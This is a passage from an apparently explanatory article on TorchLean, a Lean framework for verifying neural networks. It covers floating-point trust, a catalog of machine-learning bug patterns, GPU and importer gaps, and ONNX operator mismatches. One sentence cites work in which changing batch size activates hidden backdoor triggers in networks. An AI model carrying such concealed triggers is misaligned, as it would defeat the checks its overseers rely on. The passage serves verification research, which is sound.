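For the other queries, Lean returns "unknown", since this method doesn't search for counterexamples. The outside verifier's 13 results count as TorchLean results only after Lean replays the certificates.

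Even the six proofs show only that a compiled checker accepted the bounds. Lean ran the checks in its built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic its kernel can't verify, so anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust that rounding in the checker did not affect the result.

A smaller test used a linear classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs for 8 × 8 pixel images. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, Lean's checker confirmed that the label stays correct if each input changes by up to 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. Both experiments show that the path from an outside file to a Lean check works, but not that it works for networks of practical size.

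### The bug zoo

TorchLean's *BugZoo Catalog* has twelve entries, including the one on broadcasting. Each pairs a kind of mistake that occurs in real machine-learning software with a small definition or theorem in Lean.

TorchLean's *BugZoo* page on attention shows PyTorch code that reverses the mask meant to keep a language model from using later words, so each position can use only later ones. With two positions and equal scores, the first should give all its weight to itself, but with the reversed mask it gives it all to the second. The second has no later position to use, so its weights become NaN. One can prove from the correct definition that changing the second word never affects the first output, but this is false for a program with the reversed mask. TorchLean's theorem states that later positions get a weight of exactly 0, which a definition with the reversed mask would not satisfy.

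Another entry covers batch normalisation, which TorchLean defines with the divisor √(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. According to the catalog, the testing tool CRADLE revealed that some backends differ in where they add ε. One alternative is to divide by √v + ε. For ε = 0.001, the results differ by about 0.05 percent when v = 1, but when v = 0 the first divisor is about 0.032 and the second is 0.001. An input 0.01 above the mean then gives an output of about 0.32 with the first divisor and 10 with the second, so a proof that the output stays below 1 would hold only for the first.

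The entry on division shows that an exact definition can also create a mismatch. Some PyTorch programs divide by zero and then hide the bad result, but the division can still spoil the derivatives. TorchLean's recommended version adds ε to the denominator. If ε were 0.01, 6/2 would become 6/2.01, or about 2.985. A user could then prove that the result stays below 2.99, although the original program returns 3.

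TorchLean's reference definition of batching applies the network to each example separately, with a theorem that selecting one row of the result is the same as running that example alone. Some GPU programs don't have this property. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, changing the batch size was enough to set off the hidden triggers.

The catalog is explicit that the theorems are about Lean definitions and so don't find these bugs in anyone's Python code. No one has measured how many real bugs the typed shapes and explicit masks would prevent.

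### What users still have to trust

TorchLean runs large calculations on GPUs through LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, whose code the proofs do not cover. The developers attach each GPU routine to a Lean operator and state the conditions under which the two should agree. They test this agreement but do not prove it.

A theorem about the Lean side may cover little of what the GPU code does. For example, *TorchLean* has a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast method for attention that works through the scores in blocks, equals ordinary attention. In the paper's sketch, the proof is a single word, because the definition of FlashAttention ignores the blocks and calls ordinary attention. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a GPU routine handles the blocks correctly. The current version also bounds the rounding error of FlashAttention's block-by-block softmax, but not for the GPU code.

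A theorem about IEEE32Exec applies to an ordinary processor's float32 arithmetic only if the two give the same results. In TorchLean, this assumption is named RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec. It is false on a processor that replaces very small numbers with 0. Any theorem that relies on the assumption has to list it, so a reader can see where the proof depends on the hardware.

Importers are a larger risk for anyone who starts from an ONNX file or a PyTorch model. A recent addition to TorchLean captures the graph of a PyTorch or JAX model that the user marks in Python, then checks the graph's structure and types. These checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program. If an importer lost the constant 0.5 from the example network, every shape would still match. Lean could then prove that the imported network's output never exceeds 2.2, even though the original network's output does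 for the input (1, 0).

*TorchLean* describes an earlier project, Achim Brucker and Amy Stell's *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), as tooling for importing models into Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, and proving safety or correctness properties there. TorchLean avoids the importer only for networks that people write in Lean. Deploying one of these on a small device would require translating it out of Lean, for example into C, which the developers leave to future work.

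The hardest part to prove is that TorchLean's operators match ONNX's. No theorem can relate TorchLean's conv2d to ONNX's Conv, because only conv2d has an exact meaning, so the project tests its operators against PyTorch and ONNX instead. The paper lists channel counts, kernel size, stride and padding as settings of conv2d, but DatTran's network also needs a dilation. Unless the conv2d tag can store a dilation, an importer has to reject that network or repeat ST's mistake.

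For the operators it covers, TorchLean could provide much of what a VNN-LIB 2.0 network theory needs, since its graphs give every node a value. But each graph in the paper uses a single number type, so it can't represent a model that mixes float32 and 8-bit tensors.

TorchLean's definitions can change, as ONNX's do. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists TorchLean releases in every month from May to August 2026. When ONNX settled the rounding of integer division, people whose proofs had assumed the other rule got no warning. If a TorchLean release changed a definition that a proof depends on, Lean would recheck the proof when its owner rebuilt the project and report an error if the theorem no longer followed.
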